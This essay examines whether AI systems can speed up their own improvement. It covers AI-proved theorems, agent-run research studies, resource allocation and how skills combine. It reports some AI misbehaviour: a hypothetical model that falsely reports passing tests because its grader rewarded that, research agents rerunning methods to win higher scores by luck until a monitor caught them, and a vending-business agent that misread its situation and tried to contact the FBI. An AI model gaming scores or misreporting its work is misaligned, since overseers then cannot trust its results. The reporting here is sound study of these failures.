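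Four days later OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the cost of a delivery plan, when all the constraints are linear. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that efficient algorithms have existed for decades, but their guaranteed maximum number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that its maximum depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Lean has checked the key claims of OpenAI's 58-page paper, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

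The same batch disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. It also proved the sunflower conjecture, a well-known statement about families of sets. Kalai, who had run online collaborations on both problems in 2010 and 2015–16, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that OpenAI settled the two on one day.

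In October OpenAI also solved half of a prize problem from physics. It proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and five outside experts accepted it in November. The other half, showing that the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November.

The amount of computation behind such results varies enormously. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents and needed 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem in September. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about a century of continuous work. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a figure of roughly $2,000 for the computation needed to find solutions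 to all ten problems.

### Whether the theorems have made AI development faster

So far, probably none of these theorems has helped AI improve itself. Training a language model does not depend on the distribution of primes or on the strong nuclear force. Linear programming is more relevant, since companies use it for planning and scheduling, but developers do not use it to train neural networks. A strongly polynomial guarantee also applies to the worst case, and a method with such a guarantee may well be slower on everyday problems. The Hirsch result is even further from practical use because, Huiberts reports, the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Maier does not expect the matrix multiplication result to change practical computing either.

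Some of OpenAI's other results concern operations that computers perform constantly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers as of 7 October, includes faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies. Some of these may be useful. They are only weeks or months old, and a developer that had used one to make training cheaper would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. But Strassen's trick is a discouraging precedent, because engineers struggle to benefit from it even though it is simple and has small constants.

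A better argument for the importance of mathematics is that the training methods that produce a good mathematician may also produce a better programmer or analyst. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how three people at OpenAI brought a model to gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems after a two-month sprint. They used general-purpose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and is not specific to mathematics. If the skill transfers, proofs like Alpöge's are a sign that models are getting better at reasoning in general, which could speed up AI research even if nobody uses the theorems. How far it transfers has to be tested empirically and cannot be inferred from a list of famous theorems.

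This affects how to read premise 1. The mathematics that has demonstrably improved AI systems so far is mostly algorithm design and careful measurement, at a level that many good engineers reach. An AI could help improve AI well before it could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even a system that could prove it might contribute little to the next training run.

### Why mathematics advanced early

Mathematics gives an unusually reliable training signal. A model writes many attempts at a proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts an attempt only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. No human has to grade the attempts, wrong answers do no damage, and persuasive but false arguments earn no reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the accepted proofs. The improved model can prove harder statements, and those proofs become new training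 material. PulseAugur's *OpenAI's neural prover masters olympiad math problems with iterative learning* summarises how an early OpenAI prover for Lean used this method on high-school olympiad problems.

Errors get through when nobody uses a proof checker such as Lean. OpenAI warns that some of its results without Lean proofs may have problems, and in October it withdrew three such manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgment, because it would also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about.

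AlphaEvolve is guided by a score rather than a yes or no, so the choice of score matters a lot. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the researchers asked for a construction that works for every whole number n, but scored only the cases where n is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best answer for every perfect square, sometimes without finding the principle behind it. For other values of n, its construction was only sometimes optimal. The scoring was accurate but covered only part of what the researchers had asked for. Automatic scoring also excludes any task that needs manual experiments, a limit Novikov and colleagues accept.

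### Where theory follows experiment

Most advances in machine learning have come from trying things and keeping what worked, with theory coming later, if at all. For example, Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, came out in 2014 with a proof that it converges on the best answer for a certain class of simple problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails. Developers mostly kept using it because it trained their networks well.

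In older fields, too, programmers have found faster methods before mathematicians explained them. The textbook simplex method for linear programming moves from corner to corner of the shape that the constraints define. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means that this version cannot be efficient in every case. But Huiberts notes that real software uses many special tricks, including small deliberate changes to the constraints. She and her colleagues only recently proved that a version that changes the constraints in this way is always efficient.

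Predictions of how training scales also depend on experiment. A common formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the model's error on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. The formula is simple and very useful, because it lets a developer estimate the result of an expensive run from cheap ones. But no theorem supplies E, A, B, a or b. Researchers train a series of smaller models and fit the constants to the results, and they may have to do it again when the data or the architecture changes.

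Proofs about changes to an AI work well when somebody can write down exactly what has to stay the same. For example, AlphaEvolve's simplified chip circuit had to compute the same function as the old one, which engineers can verify. That is a much weaker result than a proof that a change is an improvement, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed. Nobody can yet start such a proof for "a more capable research assistant", because the phrase has no formal definition. The lack of such definitions also limits what proof checking can do for human oversight.

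A much stronger mathematician might change this by finding a theory of deep learning that predicts how a new design will perform before anyone trains it. That would be a big step towards compounding, because calculation would replace slow and expensive experiments. Such a theory isn't obviously impossible, and after the autumn of 2026 it would be rash to bet heavily against AI on any precisely stated mathematical problem. But how well a network learns also depends on its data, which is a record of human language and behaviour that no axioms describe. Without such a theory, even a superhuman mathematician has to train models to find out which ideas work, and choose which experiments are worth running.

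## What experimental science adds to self-improvement

One round of experimental research on AI has six steps: notice a problem, form a hypothesis about its cause, design a test, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next.

Suppose a coding model starts reporting that its programs pass their tests when they do not. A researcher might guess that the grader used in training rarely checked the test logs, so it rewarded confident reports whether or not they were true. To test this, she trains several copies of a small model with the old grader and several with a grader that reads the logs. She needs several of each because models that differ only in their random starting weights can behave differently after the same training. If false reports become rarer only with the stricter grader, the result supports her guess, but she still has to check that those models have not simply stopped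 reporting results. Then she must decide whether to repeat the test on a larger model, look for a remedy that uses fewer resources or move on to a more important problem.

### Which steps AI does well

AI does best in the middle of the experimental cycle, after someone has chosen the question. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck describes using Codex, the company's coding agent, to prepare experiments in unfamiliar parts of the codebase. Codex reads colleagues' discussions, collects useful code from their unfinished projects, and writes notes with links to its sources. It then sets up the experiment and chooses many of its settings.

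Agents are also good at keeping experiments running. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team ended its sessions. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that by October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though a long running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work.

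AI's record on generating hypotheses is mixed but improving. The Decoder describes case studies in which immunologists used GPT-5, a 2025 model, to refine hypotheses and design experiments. OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked these cases and that the model sometimes made up plausible mechanisms. A year later, OpenAI staff discussed some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and still credited them to people, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

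Interpreting results is harder. In eight case studies, mostly from biology, research groups used coding agents to modernise old scientific software. The Decoder reports that much of the work moved from writing code to checking the results. When an experiment tests an AI agent, a bad score may come from the model, its memory, its tools or the way these interact. Liu and colleagues point out that noisy or biased feedback can then lead a system to change a part that was not at fault.

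People still make most of the decisions. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share in August, although every category had grown since January. That share might understate what agents can do, because researchers might be slow to delegate tasks to them. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' judgment. METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic's research from August to October, reached a similar view. According to Globaia's summary, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers see "signs of life".

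### How often agents finish a research task

In November OpenAI followed its September report with *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". It estimates how often agents complete tasks from researchers without a person stepping in, and groups the tasks by how long each would probably take a human. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

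| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed at most tasks of both lengths, but their success rate on the longer ones nearly tripled in seven months. The researchers' choice of tasks may have affected that increase. The increase overstates how much the models improved if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understates it if they began delegating harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI cautions that it cannot separate these effects with its data.

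The type of task also matters a great deal. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This contradicts the common view that AI is better at coding than at judgment. One possible reason is that code that serves users has to be fast as well as correct, on particular hardware and under heavy use, while many faults in a training run are easy to see in its logs. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter.

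The method probably favours work with clear outcomes. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. A task such as "find out why this idea didn't work" may well have been left out for that reason. In the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

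Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. None of these measures assesses whether the completed tasks were worth doing.

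### A language model from one prompt

Conitzer tried a small experiment that almost any user could repeat. He asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its computing environment, but didn't tell it how. The AI trained a small model without further help. When he then asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success.

The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, as expected with so little computing power. Conitzer concludes mainly that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically. Programmers have published many complete recipes for training small language models, so the AI had little need to form its own hypotheses. This was also a single informal trial, with no measure of how much the improvements helped and no comparison with a beginner following a tutorial.

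Conitzer suggests that an AI might need only a few key algorithmic improvements to train a model more powerful than itself. His trial does not test this, because finding such improvements is very different from following a recipe.

### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), people chose the problems and the tests, and AI agents did the rest of the research. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

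For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. It had to finish the paper before seeing how the method performed, so that it could not change its reasoning to fit the outcome. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or imitating a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.

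The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

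For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further trials kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas for comparison. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

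The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. The result is better evidence for the value of fast, repeated testing than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

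Many of those ideas were conventional. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods followed the same published approach. But when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents develop it, those runs did only about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, though the $4 excludes the cost of training the small models. In a similar study in April, Anthropic put the combined cost of model use and training at $22 an hour.

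The agents also had some bad scientific habits. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Human scientists do this too, and the monitor detected it because somebody had anticipated it.

The check for side effects had a subtler problem. It rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but it could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance. But if the methods did no harm and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all ten falling would be roughly one in a thousand. This is only a rough guide, because the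 ten cases are not fully independent. A good experimenter would investigate the pattern before using any of the methods.

The study's last experiment comes closest to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by one common index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a test of good behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. A model can therefore improve a stronger model's behaviour, but better behaviour would not by itself make the stronger model a better researcher.

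### What only an experiment can settle

Agents that can test a method in half an hour do not need to be good at predicting which methods will work. If five agents split 150 methods between them, each runs about 30 tests, which takes about 15 hours. If each test were a large training run lasting three months, the same work would take seven and a half years.

More chips would help only up to a point. A developer with enough chips could run all 150 tests at once and finish in three months, but then no test could build on the results of another. In one of Chen and colleagues' trials, agents that could read each other's results closed 23.3 percent of the gap, while agents that could not closed 17.1 percent. Each version ran only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. OpenAI's researchers also seem to value experiments highly. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give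 up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep their coding agents, but only 30 percent of its compute.

Small training runs can replace large ones only for some questions. Researchers can use them to predict a large model's average error well, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether it will have a particular skill or fault. A technique that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one.

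Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may show up only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Some facts also depend on people or their bodies. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's admission that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

### Getting more from each experiment

A better reasoner might need fewer experiments, because it could reuse old data, notice when a planned test cannot distinguish between two explanations, and predict more from small runs. This is true to some extent, and the history of training language models shows roughly how much better reasoning can reduce the need for experiments.

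In 2020 a team at OpenAI concluded from small training runs that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that, for the same increase in compute, size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. To confirm this they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained with about the same compute. Better experiments and analysis had shown that developers were wasting a large part of their compute.

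Hoffmann's team also had a plausible but wrong explanation for the earlier mistake. They thought the OpenAI team had not adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, to the length of each run. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues showed this explanation was wrong by reproducing the 2020 result and changing the suspected causes one at a time. One real cause was that the OpenAI team had left the network's last layer out of its count of computation, which a very careful reader might have spotted without running an experiment. The other causes were details of how the OpenAI team had started and tuned its training runs, and Porian's team needed new runs to show how much those mattered.

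Biology has examples of both kinds. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured over half a century. It can now predict many others within hours, often saving months of laboratory work.

Reasoning from existing data was not enough to predict the effects of the heart drug torcetrapib. The drug raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, so Pfizer had reason to expect it to prevent heart attacks. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 of those who did not, and Pfizer abandoned it. Earlier trials had shown that the drug raised blood pressure, so a better reasoner might have been more worried. But to weigh that harm against the benefit, it would have needed to know how large each would be over several years, and no analysis of the earlier data could have reliably shown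 that.

AI research is easier to speed up in this way than medicine. A developer can copy a model exactly, change one thing, test the change on a smaller version first and repeat the test as often as the budget allows, while a doctor can do none of this with a patient. An AI that reasons better should therefore avoid more experiments when it works on AI than on drugs, and it could become far better than people at improving AI while medical knowledge still advanced at the pace of clinical trials.

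## How an AI would decide where to spend its resources

Self-improvement is an investment. Compute used to train a better successor is unavailable for answering customers' questions or searching for a new drug, so whoever controls the compute has to give up some results now for a chance of better results later.

Suppose an AI has a job that will take 100 days, and it could first spend time making itself 10 percent faster. The faster version would finish in 91 days, so the improvement is worthwhile only if the AI can find it in less than 9. For a 1,000-day job, it could spend about 90 days searching. The limit also rises with the number of copies that benefit. If a thousand copies each have a 100-day job and can use the same improvement, the search can take up to about 9,000 days of one copy's work before it uses more time than it saves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) gives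 the general reason in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Discovering and installing a more efficient method takes resources once, but the method then saves resources for as long as the system runs.

AI companies already make this choice on a large scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to running models for users and $5 billion to research and development. Most of the research and development money paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models, by the same estimate.

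### Omohundro's resource balance principle

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, proposed a rule for dividing resources that he called the resource balance principle. His example is a designer dividing the space in a human body between the heart and the lungs. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take it from the lungs. The transfers should continue until the last unit of space brings the same benefit in both organs, because after that no transfer can improve the body.

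The same reasoning applies to dividing hardware between memory and processing, or effort between mathematical theorems. Omohundro also applied it to what a system should remember. The system should give full storage space to a lesson about tigers that could save its life, but it can compress less important memories and forget experiences that will never be relevant again. He expected a self-improving AI to rebalance itself this way early on, and he called the rule "a universal principle" in the abstract of his paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007).

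Omohundro expected AIs to follow it because every departure from it wastes something. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, burning fuel for no benefit. A system that can inspect and change itself has a reason to get rid of such habits before they waste its resources. Evolution removes only habits that did harm in situations the animal's ancestors met. For example, Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month.

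Today's language models are more like the bird in one respect. Training shaped their habits on particular kinds of tasks, and nobody gave them an explicit measure of benefit to maximise. The principle is therefore more useful for judging how an AI divides its resources than for predicting what it will do.

### What a better balance is worth

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and two uses for it. The first use returns 4√x from x units, and the second returns 3√y from y units. Both have diminishing returns, since four times the compute only doubles the result. One more unit adds about 2/√x in the first use and 1.5/√y in the second. These gains are equal, at about 0.25, when x is 64 and y is 36.

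| First use | Second use | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 36 | 64 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 |

A developer that knows nothing about the two uses and splits its compute evenly still gets 99 percent of the best possible return. It could make up the difference by buying two more units. Near the best split, a unit of compute does almost as much good in one use as in the other, so moving it barely changes the return. But the loss grows faster than the error, and doubling the error from 14 units to 28 makes the loss four times as large.

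The gain also comes only once, because after the developer reaches 64 and 36, further rebalancing doesn't help until the returns change. The 0.7 percent that AlphaEvolve's scheduling method recovers for Google is about what one would expect at a company whose engineers had already tuned its data centres carefully.

Following the principle can lead to a very poor allocation when returns increase, meaning each extra unit adds more than the last. If the two uses returned x² and y², an even split would satisfy the principle, because one more unit would add the same amount to each. But the total would be 5,000, while putting everything into either use would give 10,000. Some real investments have increasing returns, at least up to a point. For example, a half-built chip factory makes no chips. If gains in AI research compound strongly enough, self-improvement might also have increasing returns,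 and a developer would do better to concentrate its resources than to balance them.

### Choosing which experiments to run

An AI has more to gain from choosing experiments well. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments and 10 percent of its ideas work, so it makes 10 discoveries. If better judgment raises the success rate to 30 percent, it makes 30 discoveries with the same compute. At the old rate, 30 discoveries would have required three times as much compute. The laboratory gets this benefit again with every new batch of experiments.

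A hit rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and a laboratory where nearly every experiment succeeds is probably testing only safe ideas. One important discovery may also be worth more than 30 minor ones.

In the square-root example, the developer knows what each use will return, so finding the best split takes only a few lines of algebra. A researcher choosing between experiments doesn't know the returns, so most of the skill is in estimating them.

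### Kruel's objection

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who often argued with MIRI's supporters on the LessWrong forum around 2011, doubted that an AI could make such estimates about its own intelligence. To decide whether to become much more intelligent, by a gap like that between chimpanzees and humans, it would need to know roughly where to find the better design and how much time and resources the search would take. But it would lack the insights that set the better mind apart from its own. Kruel thought an AI could estimate the value of smaller steps, such as the gap between an average person and a very clever one, but doubted that many small steps would add up to a large one.

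He also argued that self-improvement might use more resources than it was worth. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* compares intelligence to a searchlight whose reach may grow more slowly than the distance to the next discovery, a possibility that Good did not rule out. In that case, a rational AI might do better to work on its goal with the intelligence it has, or to buy better sensors. It would also have to obtain the resources for its first improvements before those improvements could help it.

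The first part of the objection overstates how much certainty a decision requires. Suppose an AI has a 1,000-day job, and a five-day search has a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to halve it. The search would save 50 days on average, so it is worth doing even if the AI doesn't understand the improvement in advance. But the AI's estimate of the odds has to be roughly right, and for a leap as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, any estimate would be little more than a guess.

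The second part is a serious possibility, but Kruel supported it with analogies, and finding out whether costs exceed gains takes measurement. His argument is also weaker for a company than for a single AI with a single goal, because a company can spread the cost of one improvement over millions of users, and investors will pay for the improvement before it earns anything.

### How laboratories decide without knowing the answer

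Developers partly avoid Kruel's problem by testing ideas in stages. One standard method, successive halving, gives many ideas a small test each, then gives the better half a test twice as large, and so on until one idea is left. Starting with 64 ideas and one unit of compute each, every round uses 64 units, and the last idea gets a full-size test of 64 units in the seventh round. The whole process uses 448 units, while testing every idea at full size would use 4,096.

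OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the finished model's error by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. OpenAI had to assume that the smooth trend across smaller models would continue, but it didn't have to understand how a more capable model would think.

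Extrapolating from earlier models sometimes gives the wrong answer. The same report includes a test called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to judge whether someone's bet was sensible. For example, a person might accept a 90 percent chance of losing $900 for a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and happen to win. The model should answer that the bet was foolish. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, apparently because they judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 got almost every case right. A developer extrapolating from the earlier results would have concluded that scale was making models worse at a skill that matters a great deal for allocating resources.

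Successive halving has a similar weakness, since it discards any idea that starts slowly but would have done best at full scale. A completely new approach may have no smaller version to test and no past results to extrapolate. Kruel's objection still applies to ideas like these, and a laboratory can only set aside part of its budget for long shots and guess which ones to try.

### How well AI predicts which ideas will work

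In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked language models which had performed better. Off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. But a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other pairs and given a tool for finding relevant papers was right 77 percent of the time. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64 percent, while human experts scored 49 percent, which is about chance. It also scored 64 percent on new, unpublished ideas.

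Even these modest figures could matter a lot when ideas are easy to generate. Suppose again that one idea in ten works, and that a laboratory has the AI choose each experiment through a knockout contest among eight ideas. If the AI picks the working idea over the failing one 77 percent of the time, the hit rate rises from 10 to about 31 percent. At 64 percent accuracy, it rises only to 19 percent. Both results optimistically assume that the AI's mistakes in different rounds are independent, when it will probably misjudge the same idea more than once.

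Models have done worse at judging whole research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), the best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of pairs of proposals, while humans would agree on an estimated 77 percent. However, agreeing with experts is not the same as predicting success, since Wen's experts were sometimes wrong about what would succeed.

### Choosing medical tests

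A doctor who orders tests also has to decide which information is worth paying for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test of this skill. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the model invents one that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and the test prices come from an American health system's published list.

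Microsoft's MAI-DxO system makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. The second picks the tests that best tell those diseases apart, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, while the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

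| 2025 results | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel ran on the same model and matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. Better allocation can therefore be worth far more than 1 percent when a system starts far from the best balance, as o3 did by ordering so many tests. The table also shows diminishing returns. The most accurate version spent almost $4,800 more per patient than the cheaper one and got 5.6 more cases right per hundred, which comes to about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

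Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the journal's difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. A version tuned to save money scored 81 percent on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

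These were simulations, and the physicians worked alone, although a real hospital would probably have called in specialists for many of the harder cases. The journal's patients also all had an illness, so participants could do badly by ordering the wrong tests but never had to recognise a patient who needed none.

AI does badly at deciding where to spend resources. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in which 24 AI systems wrote treatment plans for 200 real visits to clinics and emergency departments. Their plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans. In the two-thirds of visits where the physician had ordered no tests, every AI system recommended some, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine were no more economical than general chatbots. Telling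 the AI systems to watch costs only partly closed the gap with physicians.

Some of the extra tests may have been worth the money. The physicians could also examine their patients, while the AI systems had only notes. Still, an AI with this habit would waste money if it managed research, because it would keep paying for experiments whose results could not change its next decision.

Medicine is also an easier setting than research because doctors mostly choose among known diseases, use tests with known prices, and often learn within days or weeks whether they were right. MAI-DxO's results are good evidence that AI can choose the next test once somebody has posed the problem, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which problem deserves a billion dollars of compute.

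### Managing a budget over time

An AI would also have to keep allocating resources sensibly over hundreds of decisions. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, tested this by giving an AI agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine. The agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 in cash and goods on average, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried. But in its worst run, Claude finished with less than its initial $500.

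The bad runs usually began with a small mistake, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it was still on its way. Some agents never recovered, including one that decided its business had closed, noticed that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Later models have more than doubled Claude's average, so these particular failures may be mostly in the past. But when an AI manages a research budget, its worst result matters as well as its average. It can waste a few of a thousand small experiments without much harm, but if it commits most of a year's compute to one training run based on a mistaken assumption, good decisions elsewhere will not make up for it.

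## How gains in skill build on one another

Research uses mathematics, experimental science and resource allocation together, so the value of a gain in one skill depends on the other two. Suppose a competent human scores 1 in each skill, while an AI scores 10 in mathematics, 10 in experimental science and 1 in resource allocation. The AI's overall research ability could be anywhere from 1 to 7, depending on how well strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

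### Combining three skills

Suppose an AI scores 10, 10 and 1 on three skills. If each skill can fully replace the others, its overall ability is the ordinary average, 7. If the skills multiply, it is the geometric mean, the cube root of 10 × 10 × 1, or about 4.6. The harmonic mean, 3 / (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/1) = 2.5, suits skills that replace one another poorly, as when every project passes through three stages and the slowest takes most of the time. With a strict bottleneck, no skill can replace another, and overall ability equals the lowest score, 1.

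| Rule | Scores 10, 10, 1 | After doubling mathematics | After doubling allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 7 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Strict bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Economists describe these differences with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for the ordinary average, 1 for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and 0 for the strict bottleneck. When it is below 1, one weak skill caps overall ability, however much the other skills improve. Under the harmonic mean, even infinitely good mathematics and science would raise this AI's ability only from 2.5 to 3.

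If all three skills doubled together, overall ability would double under every rule for combining them. The choice of rule matters because AI's skills have improved unevenly. The right rule probably depends on how much experiments cost. Agents can make up for poor judgment by trying many methods only if tests are quick. The same skills might therefore substitute for one another fairly well in work on small models but hardly at all in planning a large training run.

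Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar point about research tasks, treating them as complements. Older economic models count researchers in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If tasks are complements, progress depends on both the share of tasks that AI can do and how much work it does per unit of compute, and whichever improves more slowly limits the pace. When only the work per unit of compute improves, research still has to wait for the tasks that need people, and when AI can only do a larger share of tasks, the same compute has to cover more of them.

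A bottleneck is less severe if people can move to it. Suppose AI does 90 percent of research tasks, with unlimited capacity, and all the researchers move to the remaining 10 percent. Each remaining task then gets ten times as much human effort. In Tadepalli's model, research output could then rise at most tenfold if the tasks are strict bottlenecks for one another, or at most a hundredfold if they combine like the harmonic mean. Going beyond these limits requires AI to take over more of the tasks that people still do.

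### The growth equation

The rules above give an AI's ability at one moment. Whether progress compounds depends on how that ability affects the speed of the next gain. Ord starts with an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = k × A^r
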